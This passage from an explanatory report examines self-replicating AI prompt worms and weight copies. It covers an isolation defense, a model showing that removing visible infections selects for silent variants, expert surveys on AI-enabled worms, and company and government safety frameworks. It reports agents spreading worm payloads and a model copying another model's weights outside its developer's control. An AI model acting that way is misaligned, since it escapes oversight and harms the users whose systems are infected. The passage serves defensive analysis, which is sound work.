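- After reading a web page or a stranger's message, the agent can still summarize and analyze, but it needs approval to send messages or change trusted files.

The defense blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated on one of their three frameworks. They also proved that no replicator can complete the sequence if the software checks every relevant read and action, stored text never loses its labels, the initial files are clean, and the model cannot declare a text safe by itself. The proof also assumes that risky actions are blocked, so a replicator can still get through if a person approves them out of habit.

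Zha and Wang report that agents continued their ordinary work with the defense in place, but they have not published how much it slows an agent down. They acknowledge that it would make agents' memories less flexible. The burden would vary with the job. A coding agent that rarely reads outside text might seldom need approval, while an e-mail assistant that answers 50 strangers a day might need it 50 times.

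### Does removing visible cases select for concealment?

Suppose that a conspicuous variant and a silent one both have an R0 of 2.5. Defenders then start to remove conspicuous infections so quickly that each causes only 0.5 others, but they never notice the silent ones. Starting from 99 conspicuous infections and one silent infection, the outbreak develops like this:

| Generation | Conspicuous | Silent | Total |
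|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 3 | 52 |
| 2 | 25 | 6 | 31 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| 4 | 6 | 39 | 45 |
| 5 | 3 | 98 | 101 |

Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The defenders see visible cases halve in every generation, even after the total has begun to rise. Partial detection has selected for concealment, so a count of visible cases misses the growth.

Suppose they instead block 70% of transmission for both variants. Each infection then causes 0.75 others, the total falls to about 24 after five generations, and the silent variant still makes up 1% of it. Once an outbreak has settled, this kind of blocking also avoids the pressure toward faster, more harmful variants that random removal creates.

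Blocking transmission is safer only if it works about equally well against all variants. A filter for known wordings doesn't meet that condition. Isolation doesn't depend on how a text is worded, so rewording alone gives a variant no advantage, though a designer might still find a way around isolation.

Selection for concealment also requires that silence pass from one copy to the next. Many of *AgentWorm*'s silent carriers ran Kimi-K2.5, which often refused to carry out the payload. The same text could be conspicuous in a host running another model. Removing the visible cases would then leave a larger share of the infections in Kimi agents without making the text any harder to detect. Defenders could test whether the silence comes from the text or the model by checking whether copies from silent hosts remain silent in other models.

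Removing visible cases is still worthwhile, because it limits the damage and slows the spread.

### How much ordinary security already covers

A copied scaffold or model has to gain access to someone else's machine before it can run there, so ordinary security should stop many of them. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) places the danger in poorly secured internet-connected devices. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments and companies to fix decades-old problems, including insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance.

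This argument has some historical support. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) notes that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, some of which infected tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers use them.

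However, problems that have lasted for decades are unlikely to disappear within months, especially on cheap television boxes that few people maintain.

Ordinary security is also less effective against prompts. An agent that reads a message, saves a note and writes to a colleague may be using only permissions its owner gave it. Those permissions control which actions the agent can take, regardless of whose text led it to take them. Zha and Wang stopped their worm's whole cycle only by switching off both file writing and messaging, which also prevented the agent from doing its job. The new defenses therefore add the most against prompts, while patches and logins remain the first defense against scaffolds and weight copies.

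### What experts expect from AI-enabled worms

Halstead and Righetti work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Between July 2025 and January 2026, they and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting events). Each wave of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, who had read an earlier version of the study.

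The survey concerned worms that destroy or encrypt data, like the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They argue that the hardest part of making such a worm is developing an "elite exploit", a way to break into widely used software that gives the attacker extensive control and needs no action by the user. Experts and superforecasters broadly agreed.

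Respondents compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which it enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months. In the second case:

- The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled.
- Median expected damage from all such worms that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

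These are estimates of what would follow if AI reached that level, not forecasts that it would do so in 2026. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was much better at developing exploits than the models available during the survey.

Respondents assumed by default that developers would release the models' weights openly and without safeguards. The survey also asked what would happen if developers instead kept the weights private and added safeguards, or gave trusted defenders access four months before an open release. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either alternative would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Safeguards would mainly hinder less skilled attackers. Several respondents doubted that four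 months was long enough, and some argued that an eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit.

The survey dealt with people using AI to build worms, so it is little help in judging whether copies would evolve on their own. It matters for monitoring because more people able to design worms would produce more new variants. If a trait appeared suddenly, defenders would then have even more reason to suspect a new release before suspecting selection.

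### Company frameworks and government rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has no separate threshold for self-replication. Its four thresholds cover help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, help with new types, sabotage by misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields.

Anthropic covers part of this subject under sabotage. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists eight pathways to harm, including "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation". Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control. The report focused on Claude Opus 4.6 and rated the overall risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible.

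In the Palisade Research test, the same model copied Qwen's weights rather than its own, so its behavior would not count as self-exfiltration. A prompt that spreads between customers' agents would not count either. A framework that covers only escaping models could miss both.

*AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year*, an anonymous Live in the Future article that is rather alarmed in tone, reports that Anthropic's policy used to give self-replication more weight. According to the article, the ability would have triggered stricter safeguards in 2023, became only a checkpoint in late 2024, and was dropped from the thresholds in February 2026. Anthropic describes the February version as a comprehensive rewrite, so the omission was part of a much larger change. The article also reports that OpenAI moved self-replication to a list of research topics, where the ability alone would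 not prevent a model's release.

Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous abilities, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers document the safety of a major training run before continuing it, and said a framework for this was still in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes general protections: training models to behave well, isolating them during research, blocking dangerous uses and monitoring what they do. These could stop a replicator on OpenAI's own systems, but not a copy of an open-weight model running elsewhere.

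Governments rely partly on such company policies. Halstead and Righetti note that California and New York require leading developers to publish and follow frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and that the European Union requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test for and reduce systemic risks. China's first AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024, named self-replication among the ways AI might escape human control, but it was non-binding guidance.
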